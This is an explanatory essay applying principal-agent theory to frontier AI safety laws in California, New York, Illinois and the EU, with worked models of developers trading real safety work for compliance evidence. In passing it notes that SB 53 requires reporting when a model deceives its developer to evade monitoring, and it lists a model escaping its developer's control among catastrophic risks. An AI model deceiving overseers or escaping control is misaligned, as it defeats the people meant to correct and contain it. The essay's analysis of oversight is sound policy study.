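# Principal-Agent Models of AI Safety Regulation: Compliance Evidence and Real Harm Reduction

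## What is the principal-agent problem between a regulator and an AI developer?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to do work that the agent knows more about. Car owners rely on mechanics in this way, and shareholders rely on managers. The agent's better knowledge does damage when the two parties' interests differ and the principal sees only limited evidence of the work, such as an invoice or a quarterly result.

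In the regulation of advanced AI, the principal is the regulator, acting for the public, and the agent is the developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains the most capable models. The public wants the developer to keep the chance of serious harm low, but the regulator cannot observe that chance directly. It sees documents, test results and audit reports, most of which the developer wrote or paid for. The regulator also doesn't hire the developer, as a car owner hires a mechanic. The developer builds models for its customers and investors, and the regulator can change its incentives only from outside, through penalties, permissions and disclosure requirements.

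Writers on AI also use "principal-agent problem" for the relationship between an AI system, as the agent, and its user or developer, as the principal. Here the developer is the agent. The two problems overlap when a developer must report on its own model, because it is then the principal in relation to the model and the agent in relation to the public. For example, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to tell the state if a model deceives the developer to get around its monitoring, when the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

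### How much care to take before release

Take a developer that has finished training a model and could release it next month. It can first spend money on care by testing the model for dangerous abilities, building filters against misuse, guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), or delaying release while staff investigate further. Suppose the danger is a single accident that would cost $10 billion, and that each extra dollar of care buys less safety than the one before. The figures below are illustrative.

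| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Care plus harm, for society | Care plus harm, for a developer that bears a quarter of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $200 million | $200 million | $50 million |
| $20 million | 1% | $100 million | $120 million | $45 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $50 million | $100 million | $62.5 million |
| $100 million | 0.4% | $40 million | $140 million | $110 million |

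Society does best if the developer spends $50 million, but the developer does best if it spends $20 million. The extra $30 million would reduce total expected harm by $50 million but save the developer only $12.5 million.

The three quarters of the harm that the developer does not count is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. A criminal may use a model to hurt someone who is not a customer, so the developer's prices do not reflect that person's loss. Courts may fail to trace the harm to the model, and a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. The developer counts the remaining quarter because accidents bring lawsuits, drive away customers and alarm investors.

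Governor JB Pritzker described the same incentive when he signed Illinois's frontier AI law, warning against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", as Capitol News Illinois reported. An analysis for the California Assembly of an earlier bill, SB 1047, opens with a June 2024 letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who wrote that AI companies have strong "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Pritzker was defending his own bill and the employees were dissenters, so they are not neutral witnesses, and neither statement includes an estimate of the uncounted share. The letter does show that the worry predates the statutes and comes partly from inside the companies.

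A principal-agent problem requires more than an externality. Factory smoke is an externality, but an inspector can meter it and the state can tax it. The AI case is harder because no one can measure how much care a developer takes.

To know that it should order the developer to spend $50 million, the regulator would need the figures in the table. The right amount differs from model to model, because a system that can help design a pathogen needs more work than one that cannot, and the developer learns which kind it has from its own tests. Economists use the term hidden information for facts that the agent knows before any rule is applied. The developer's knowledge is incomplete too, but it is usually better than the regulator's. Even if the regulator ordered the right amount, it would control how much the developer spends but not how carefully the developer works. The same $50 million could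 pay for months of patient probing by skilled staff, or for a long report on tests that everyone expected the model to pass. What the staff do with the money is hidden action. Moral hazard is the tendency of a party to take too little care when its actions are hidden and it does not bear their full consequences.

Judging the developer by results is of limited help because accidents are rare. The model has a 99% chance of causing no accident if the developer spends $20 million on care, and a 99.5% chance if it spends $50 million. A regulator who thought the two sums equally likely, and then saw the model run without an accident, would put the chance that the developer had spent $50 million at 0.995 / (0.995 + 0.99), or about 50.1%. An accident-free record is therefore almost no evidence of care. An accident would be stronger evidence, favoring the smaller sum by two to one, but it would cause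 $10 billion in harm.

Legislators have partly accepted this position. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and has public bodies check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's study of the California, New York and Illinois laws for the American Enterprise Institute, argues for beginning with compulsory disclosure because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology. That is a good reason not to write a level of care into a statute, but it leaves open how much the disclosures reveal about the care a developer takes. The California legislature's findings in SB 53 acknowledge that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking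 due care", which the regulator cannot observe.

### Compliance evidence and real harm reduction

*Compliance evidence* is whatever the regulator can observe, including safety frameworks (a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks), test results, reports, certificates and audit opinions. *Real harm reduction*, which is what the public wants, is the fall in expected harm that the developer's work brings about, whether or not anyone can observe it. In the table, a developer that spends $50 million instead of nothing reduces expected harm by $150 million. No document records that figure, and in most years no event reveals it.

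Compliance evidence and real harm reduction often increase together. A team that finds a way around its model's safeguards, closes it, and documents the discovery and the fix improves both. But a developer can also put in *evidence effort*, work that improves the compliance evidence without reducing harm, and the two can diverge in other ways.

The crudest form of the problem is false evidence, where a developer reports tests that its staff never ran or says it follows its framework when it does not. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

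A developer can also provide true evidence that has little bearing on harm. Under SB 53, every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. A developer whose revenue is below the threshold for a large developer has to include only seven items: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. All seven can be accurate while the chance of an accident stays at 2%. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, which is much more useful, but it still chooses the danger thresholds and the tests, and writes the summaries itself.

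In the remaining case the rule does not cover the harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, in the text that AGORA reproduces, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few listed forms:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
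- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Many harms fall outside this definition, including an accident that injures 40 people and a thousand separate incidents that injure one person each. The clause on cyberattacks does not cover an attack that a human criminal closely directs, no matter how much of the work the model does. Falls in share prices do not count as property damage. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft alone is not a "critical safety incident".

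Only false evidence and uninformative evidence are moral hazard in the strict sense. In both, the developer makes a choice that the regulator cannot see, and benefits because rewards and penalties depend on what the regulator can see. An uncovered harm can occur without the developer hiding anything. Even if the developer were completely candid and an inspector sat in on every meeting, no duty would cover the 40 injured people. Closer monitoring would not fix this, because the problem is the scope of the rule. When a model causes harm even though its developer complied with the law, the remedy therefore depends on which of these problems occurred. An auditor may catch a false statement, uninformative evidence calls for better tests, and the legislature has to change the definitions if they leave out the harm.

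### What developers must now show

California's SB 53 has become a template for other states' AI safety laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed the approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on the same core requirement, that developers implement and publish safety frameworks, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it.

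All three statutes apply to a "frontier developer", one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The table lists what a large developer must show under each law, and the equivalent for the most capable models under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024.

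| Law | What the developer must show | Who sees it | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency report at each release; incident reports within 15 days; regular summaries of risk from internal use | The public (framework and transparency report); the Office of Emergency Services (the rest) | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, with 72 hours for incident reports; a statement of ownership and contacts | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
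| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | The public; the state emergency management agency; the Attorney General; the auditor | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act | Model evaluations; assessment and mitigation of systemic risks; technical documentation; reports of serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office; national authorities in some cases | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

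Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its penalties apply only to large developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to enforce them. The public sees less than the state does because developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary of incidents.

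New York's law is worded a little more strictly than California's. California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. The RAISE Act also lets the new office add reporting duties by regulation. Before the act took effect, an amendment cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer that fails to file its ownership statement also owes up to $1,000 a day.

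The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 2028 as the start of transparency reporting. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the 2028 date to the framework and the audit, and the Act as a whole takes effect on 1 January 2027, which suggests that transparency reports are due from then. The confusion is understandable, since the reports must summarise assessments made under a framework that isn't required until 2028.

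The audit is the main new feature of Illinois SB 315. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with the California and New York laws and parts of the EU AI Act, which generally have developers assess and disclose their own risks. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who can see unredacted material, while the state receives a redacted report. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with SB 315's requirements, which is a different question from whether the model is safe.

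The EU's Act goes further. Article 55 includes a duty to mitigate systemic risks, which addresses the harm itself, and Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model directly, which none of the state laws provides for. "Systemic risk" also covers large-scale effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so fewer harms fall outside the rule. The fine also grows with the company's turnover, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion would face a 3% fine of €300 million.

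The American penalties look small compared with the developer's gain in the earlier example. By spending $20 million on care instead of $50 million, the developer comes out $17.5 million ahead, after counting its own share of the expected harm. Eighteen maximum penalties under SB 53, each of them certain, would be needed to cancel that gain. The penalties apply to missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and breaches of the developer's own framework, not to low spending on care itself. Penalties for breaching the framework come closest to addressing real conduct, but a developer can reduce its exposure to them by promising less.

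In November 2026, Moses (2026) observed in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The next day, Newsom proposed to change this. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that the plan includes baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and a state power to shut down AI systems in an emergency. The plan is a proposal, so the duties in the table remain the law.

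## Why might stricter rules about evidence produce less safety?

A $1 million fine is small compared with what a developer can save by taking less care, so a regulator might raise the fine or demand more documents and better test results. Either change gives the developer more reason to spend effort on producing evidence of compliance. Its safety staff have limited hours before a release, so this can leave less time for making the system safer. Between 1979 and 1992, economists studying mostly employers and employees found conditions under which a stronger reward for good evidence leaves the principal, such as an employer or regulator, with less of what it wanted.

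### Which signals belong in a contract

In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) asked when a principal should use an imperfect signal about what an agent did. In his model, the outcome depends on the agent's chosen effort and on chance. Both parties see the outcome, but only the agent knows the effort. The agent dislikes both effort and risk. Tying its pay to the outcome gives it a reason to work, but also means it can lose pay through bad luck. The best contract balances this incentive against the risk, and it falls short of what the parties could achieve if the principal saw the effort.

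Now suppose that both parties can see a second signal, such as a supervisor's report. Holmström proved that using the signal can make both of them better off if, and only if, it carries information about effort that the outcome does not already carry. Write *a* for the effort, *x* for the outcome and *y* for the signal. The signal is worthless exactly when the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits into two parts:

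f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

If a principal who knows *x* learns nothing more about the agent's action *a* from a signal *y*, then *y* has no value. Otherwise it has some value, however noisy it is. This is the informativeness principle. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), illustrates it with insurance against break-ins. If a customer's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much damage follows, the insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and cover the rest of the loss, because the size of the loss adds no information about the precautions beyond the break-in itself.

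In the best contract, rewards follow the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what the principal saw if the agent worked hard, divided by its probability if the agent did not. In the earlier example of care before release, an accident-free year has a ratio of only about 1.005, so it provides almost no basis for a reward. If a careful developer's model passes a safety test 80% of the time and a careless developer's model passes 60% of the time, a pass has a ratio of 1.33. A regulator who ignored the test would discard most of the information available in a normal year.

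So the principle appears to support the state laws' approach of collecting a wide range of evidence and attaching consequences to it. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes a widespread belief that the principle is the most robust result in the moral hazard literature, and credits it with substantial influence on work about pay, insurance and regulation.

Holmström's result is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it assumes that the signal costs nothing to obtain and that the contract can take any form. Holmström warned that an informative signal may not help if the parties must use a simple contract, such as a fixed rate per unit, and that his result does not measure how much a signal is worth. He also assumed that the agent dislikes risk, although that matters less than it may seem. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen,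 2024) surveys models in which the agent is indifferent to risk and the difficulty comes from a limit on what the principal can make it pay.

The assumption that matters most for regulation is that the agent makes only one kind of effort, so the signal depends only on that effort and luck. But a developer can also work on improving the signal directly. Suppose the careless developer spends a week tuning its model to the safety test and raises its pass rate from 60% to 80%, the same as the careful developer's. The likelihood ratio then falls to 1, and the regulator can no longer use a pass to tell the two developers apart.

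### An agent with several tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent who divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Its leading example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear writing. A footnote mentions a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

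In the model, the principal pays a fixed rate for each unit of measured performance. Suppose there are two tasks and the principal can measure only task 1. The best rate of reward for it is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what another unit of each task is worth to the principal. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which each becomes harder as the agent does more of the other. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measure.

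The sign of C₁₂ matters most. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), which applies similar mathematics to the design of AI systems, gives the standard terms. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. When the tasks are substitutes, the value of the unmeasured task enters the formula with a minus sign, so the principal should pay less for the measured task the more it values the unmeasured one.

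The best reward rate for a measured task can even be negative when the task is useful. Holmström and Milgrom point out that because an agent can usually lower its measured performance freely, the best practical choice may then be no reward at all, even if the measure is perfectly reliable. They prove a stronger result for a homeowner who can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention and the contractor can divide the hours freely between speed and detail, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for speed, even if the contractor does not dislike risk.

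A bonus for speed can crowd out careful, unmeasured work only if the contractor would do some of that work without being paid extra for it. An AI developer meets this condition at least in part, because it bears some of the losses from an accident even where no rule applies.

Holmström and Milgrom's evidence concerns employment. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein had studied why some electronics firms employ their own sales staff while others use independent agents on commission. The best predictor was how hard managers found it to measure an individual's sales, and firms where this was harder tended to employ their own staff. In fast food, franchise owners kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned stores in the same chains typically had no explicit incentives. Both patterns fit the theory, but they show only that firms avoid strong incentives where measurement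 is poor, not that strong incentives would have done harm. Holmström's lecture adds a case of actual harm at the bank Wells Fargo, where powerful but misaligned bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

### Measures that move differently from the goal

George Baker reached a related conclusion in 1992 using a model in which the agent makes only one kind of effort. The agent learns something about its circumstances before acting, and the principal's measure responds to effort more in some circumstances than in others. According to Holmström and Milgrom's summary of an early version of this work, the agent puts its effort in the wrong circumstances, so the best incentives are weaker than the standard theory would suggest.

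Suppose a developer knows whether its new model is novel or routine, which are equally likely, but the regulator does not. Each unit of effort spent testing a novel model yields 3 units of safety and 1 point of score. For a routine model, it yields 1 unit of safety and 3 points, because the standard tests suit it. Effort *e* costs e²/2, and the developer weighs that cost only against its reward, which is a fixed amount per point. Ideally it would put 3 units of effort into a novel model and 1 into a routine one, but under any reward per point it works three times as hard on the routine model. The best reward per point is the average product of the two yields divided by the average squared score yield, which is (3×1 + 1×3) / (1² + 3²), or 0.6. Effort is then 0.6 on the novel model and 1.8 on the routine one, and society gets only 36% of the possible gain.

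Averaged over the two kinds of model, safety and score respond equally to effort, by 2 units each. But the two responses are large at different times, which an auditor comparing only the averages would miss. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, later described performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. Here the loss comes entirely from distortion, because luck doesn't affect the score.

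### A developer that can work on safety or on the evidence

An example combines these ideas. A developer chooses an amount of real effort, *a*, and an amount of evidence effort, *b*, both zero or more. Real effort might be probing a model for dangerous abilities and repairing its safeguards. Evidence effort might be polishing the report or tuning the model to tests whose contents the developer already knows. The numbers below are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and do not come from measurements of any real developer.

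The two kinds of effort together cost

a²/2 + b²/2 + ab/2

Producing compliance evidence and reducing harm require the same specialists in the same weeks, so the last term of the cost function makes them substitutes. Each unit of one raises the marginal cost of the other by half a unit.

The regulator sees only a compliance score of 0.4*a* + *b*, where *a* is real effort and *b* is evidence effort. Real effort improves the score because good work leaves traces, but a unit of evidence effort improves it two and a half times as much. The developer gains β for each point of score, through smaller penalties or easier permission to sell, and a higher β means a stricter rule. The developer also gains 1 for each unit of real effort, because accidents would harm it too. Society gains 3 for each unit of real effort and nothing from evidence effort. The efficient choice for society is therefore *a*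 = 3 and *b* = 0, because real effort is worth increasing until its marginal cost, which equals *a* when *b* = 0, reaches 3.

The developer chooses differently. It maximizes

a + β(0.4a + b) − a²/2 − b²/2 − ab/2

If a is the developer's real effort and b is its evidence effort, another unit of real effort brings the developer 1 + 0.4β and costs it a + b/2. Another unit of evidence effort brings it β and costs it b + a/2. With no rule, β is zero and evidence effort brings nothing, so the developer puts in none and chooses a = 1.

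Under a mild rule, evidence effort is not worthwhile, so the developer sets b = 0 and a = 1 + 0.4β. Real effort rises as the rule becomes stricter, until the reward for evidence effort, β, covers the cost of its first unit, a/2. Putting a = 1 + 0.4β into β = a/2 gives β = 0.625, where real effort is 1.25.

Beyond that point the developer makes both kinds of effort, and for each the gain from another unit must equal its cost:

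1 + 0.4β = a + b/2

β = b + a/2

The second equation gives b = β − a/2. Substituting this into the first gives 1 + 0.4β = 0.75a + 0.5β, and so

a = (1 − 0.1β) / 0.75

The minus sign means real effort now falls as the rule gets stricter. In the table, society's net gain is 3a minus the cost of both kinds of effort. This leaves out the reward for the score, which only moves money between the parties.

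| Reward per point of score, β | Real effort, a | Evidence effort, b | Compliance score | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rule) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| 0.625 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.97 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.47 | 1.89 | 0.77 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 2.53 | 2.91 | −2.03 |

As β goes from 0.625 to 3, the score rises nearly sixfold while real effort falls by a quarter. Past β = 2.5, the developer does less for safety than it would with no rule. Society's net gain drops below the unregulated level much sooner, at a β of about 1.05. Real effort is still higher there than without the rule, but the developer's spending on evidence cancels out the benefit.

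A regulator watching the score would see improvement throughout. A developer that made the efficient choice would score only 1.2, compared with 1.89 for an ordinary developer when β is 2.

Real effort follows the same path if the regulator sets a pass mark instead of rewarding each point, provided the penalty for failing is large enough that the developer always passes. A pass mark of 0.5 produces real effort of 1.25. A pass mark of 2.4 brings it back to 1, and higher marks reduce it further. This differs from the ways a weak minimum standard can backfire, because the damage here comes from setting the mark too high.

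### When the reversal happens

When β rises by one unit and the developer is already making both kinds of effort, the reward for real effort rises by 0.4 and the reward for evidence effort rises by 1. The developer responds with one more unit of evidence effort, which adds 0.5 to the marginal cost of real effort. This is more than the 0.4 increase in its reward, so real effort falls.

The general condition follows from the equations that Holmström and Milgrom use for an agent's response to a change in rewards. Let the score be ga + hb. Let *c* be the amount by which evidence effort raises the marginal cost of real effort, and *d* the rate at which evidence effort raises its own marginal cost. Once the developer makes both kinds of effort, a stricter rule reduces real effort if

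c/d > g/h

The left side measures how strongly real effort and evidence effort compete, and the right side measures how much the score responds to real effort compared with evidence effort. In the example, 0.5 is greater than 0.4. To know whether stricter rules will backfire, a regulator needs to estimate both ratios, and it cannot infer either from the compliance score.

The condition fails if neither kind of effort makes the other harder, and it fails by a wide margin if each makes the other easier. For example, writing up a test can expose a gap in it, and a well-kept incident log makes the next incident easier to diagnose. Changing the last term of the cost function from +ab/2 to −ab/2 represents this, because each kind of effort then lowers the marginal cost of the other.

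| β | Real effort if the two compete | Real effort if they are unrelated | Real effort if they help each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.80 | 3.73 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 2.20 | 4.93 |

When real effort and evidence effort help each other, the developer does some documentation even with no rule, and each increase in β adds to real effort. The efficient amounts become 4 units of real effort and 2 of evidence effort, and the best β for society rises from 0.625 to about 1.15. A rule can still be too strict, because the developer eventually puts too much effort into both. But the concern that paperwork drives out safety depends on assuming that the two kinds of effort compete.

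Compliance work probably both helps and hinders safety. Writing the first forty pages of a risk assessment may force a team to think through dangers it had overlooked, but writing the next two hundred may only take up its time. This suggests that a moderate rule would improve safety and a heavy one would reduce it, even within the same company.

### Goodhart's law

Many people know this problem as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, relying on its past relationships with the rest of the economy. Those relationships broke down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart remarked in a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart 1984), that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse"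 once policymakers try to use it for control. The popular version of the law is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The two-effort example contains such a collapse. Two developers differ only in how much they gain from real effort, 1 per unit for the first and 2 for the second, perhaps because the second has more to lose from a scandal. With no rule, they choose real effort of 1 and 2 and score 0.4 and 0.8. The score ranks them correctly, and a researcher studying them would recommend it as a measure of safety. If the regulator then sets β at 2, the first developer chooses real effort of 1.07 and scores 1.89, while the second chooses 2.4 and scores 1.76. The safer developer now has the lower score because its staff are busy with real work, which makes evidence effort harder. The score still carries information about care, in Holmström's sense, but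 a regulator who still treats a higher score as a sign of greater safety will favor the less safe developer.

Taken literally, the popular version of Goodhart's law applies to every target, which is too strong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In the example, the outcome similarly depends on how much weight real effort has in the score. If the weight is 0.5 instead of 0.4, real effort stops at 1.33 and further strictness changes only the evidence. Further strictness does harm if the weight is below 0.5, but if it is above 0.5, real effort keeps rising and the measure still works as a target, though an inefficient one.

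El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach their distinction another way, without assuming that tasks compete. They study the gap between a measure and the goal, and prove that optimizing the measure can be counterproductive when the gap has a long-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not negligible. If a developer tries a hundred versions of a model and submits the one with the best safety score, a long tail makes it more likely that this version scored best because of an error in the test. Their proof assumes that the gap is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped that assumption and found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the gap have light tails. They also give an example with a long-tailed gap in which over-optimization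 occurs. An honest developer could therefore run into Goodhart's law through selection alone, with no evidence effort.

### Weaker incentives, better measures and limits on other work

The simplest response to the reversal is to keep the reward for evidence low. In the example, the best β for both safety and society's net gain is 0.625, because it is the strictest rule that does not make evidence effort worthwhile. This rule raises real effort from 1 to 1.25, closing an eighth of the gap to the efficient level of 3. A regulator limited to this one score cannot do better by adjusting the penalty.

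The regulator can do more by improving the measure. Suppose it keeps its test questions secret until the model is finished, or has outside evaluators run the tests, and this raises the weight of real effort in the score from 0.4 to 0.6. At β = 3, the developer then chooses real effort of 1.73 instead of 0.93. The best β for society rises only a little, to about 0.71, because any stricter rule still causes the developer to waste money on evidence. A better measure therefore removes the danger to safety more easily than it removes this waste.

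Reporting the same measurement less precisely is sometimes better. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2020) models an agency that sees a noisy indicator of a company's work and decides how much of it to reveal to buyers, who pay the company according to the quality they expect. The company can do productive work or window dressing, which raises the indicator without creating value. Under certain conditions on how informative the indicator is about each activity, the best rating merges either all the high results or all the low ones into a single grade. Merging the high results removes the reward for moving from very good to excellent, which helps if that is where the window dressing occurs. For AI developers, this suggests that publishing an exact safety score may be worse than certifying that a model passed. However, the result depends on buyers paying for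 expected quality, and buyers of AI models may care little about harm to strangers.

The remaining approach is to restrict what else the agent can do. Holmström and Milgrom observe that a principal can encourage a task by rewarding it or by making the alternatives less attractive, and that restrictions make most sense where performance is hard to measure. They interpret the rigid rules of bureaucracies this way. In their model, an employer lets a salesperson on commission run personal errands during working hours but forbids a clerk on a fixed wage to do so, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to return to work.

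Restrictions on evidence effort are powerful in the two-effort example. If the regulator could forbid evidence effort altogether, real effort would be 1 + 0.4β at every level of strictness, and β = 5, which does so much damage when the developer can work on the evidence, would produce the efficient choice. No regulator can observe evidence effort well enough to ban it all, but some forms are easier to see than others. A rule could fix the length and format of reports, forbid training a model on the official tests, or limit how many times a developer may retake them.

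Dividing the work may also help. Holmström and Milgrom show that when two people share a set of tasks, the principal should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to the other, so that strong incentives for the measured tasks do not draw effort away from the rest. A developer could likewise have separate staff prepare its compliance documents so that its safety researchers don't have to. If this made the two kinds of effort fully independent, stricter rules would always increase real effort, as in the middle column of the second table. But the documents would be worse if their writers never spoke to the researchers, and the two groups would still compete for the same budget and for the attention of whoever sets the release date.

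## Can a weak safety standard be worse than none?

The developer in the earlier examples did all of its own safety work, but many AI products pass through two companies. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026), the researcher Benjamin Laufer gives the example of software that summarizes doctors' notes. A large AI developer trains a general model, tests it and builds general safeguards. A medical software company then adapts the model, checks it on clinical notes and monitors its errors. The large developer cannot foresee every clinical use, and weaknesses in the general model are hard for the software company to find.

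The regulator now faces two agents, an upstream firm that builds the model and a downstream firm that adapts it. It can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either firm or both. A low floor may do harm even when it seems to require only what the firms already do, because each firm's effort depends on what it expects from the other, and a floor can change those expectations.

### Free riding between two firms

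*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) analyzes teams whose members produce something together and divide the proceeds when nobody can verify who contributed what. Suppose two firms make a product together, and each unit of safety in it earns one unit of revenue, which they split evenly. Contributing *x* units of safety costs a firm *x*², so its marginal cost is 2*x*. Their combined profit is highest when each contributes 0.5, where the marginal cost equals the full unit of revenue. But each firm receives only half of the revenue from its work, so it stops at 0.25. Total safety is 0.5 instead of 1, and each firm's profit is 0.1875 instead of 0.25.

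Holmström proved that no way of dividing the whole proceeds among the firms solves this free-riding problem. Each firm would choose the efficient level of effort only if it received the full value of its last unit of work, and two firms cannot both receive 100% of the same revenue. His remedy is to have an outsider pay the team in full if its joint output reaches the efficient level and otherwise keep the money, so that every firm loses its whole payment if output falls short. A regulator that can keep an unsafe product off the market has a similar power, but it can also make the free riding worse.

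### A floor for the downstream firm alone

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model the two firms' choices as a game. The work appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The game has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the upstream firm, the downstream firm, both or neither.
2. The firms bargain over how to split the revenue. (A June 2025 revision mostly treats the split as given.)
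3. The upstream firm chooses the model's performance and safety, or abandons the project.
4. The downstream firm improves performance, safety or both, or abandons the project.
5. The product earns revenue that rises with its final performance and safety, and the firms split it.

If either firm abandons the project, both earn nothing. Each firm's cost rises with the square of what it contributes, so every further improvement costs more than the last. The cost also includes a term like the one in the two-effort example, so improving safety can raise or lower the cost of improving performance, and vice versa.

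In the paper's main illustration, one upstream firm supplies downstream firms in three fields. When the regulator sets a minimum safety level of 1.2 for the downstream firms alone, final safety falls in two of the three fields, and so does the total across all three. In the June revision, final safety falls in all three fields.

A simpler case that Laufer and colleagues solve in full shows why. Safety is the only attribute, and the costs and revenue are the same as in the free-rider example. Without a floor, the downstream firm adds 0.25 regardless of how much the upstream firm contributes. If the upstream firm cuts its contribution by 0.1, the finished product is 0.1 less safe, and the upstream firm loses its half of the revenue that 0.1 would have earned.

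Now suppose the downstream firm must bring the product up to a safety floor of 0.4. If the upstream firm contributes nothing, the downstream firm must supply the whole 0.4 or give up the product. Supplying it costs 0.16 and brings in 0.2, so the firm complies. It stops at 0.4 because the marginal cost of more safety there is 0.8 per unit, while the marginal revenue is only 0.5. The upstream firm now earns 0.2 with no costs, compared with 0.1875 before, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

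The table applies the paper's formulas to several floors, keeping the split even.

| Upstream floor | Downstream floor | Upstream firm's contribution | Final safety | Upstream firm's payoff | Downstream firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
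| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
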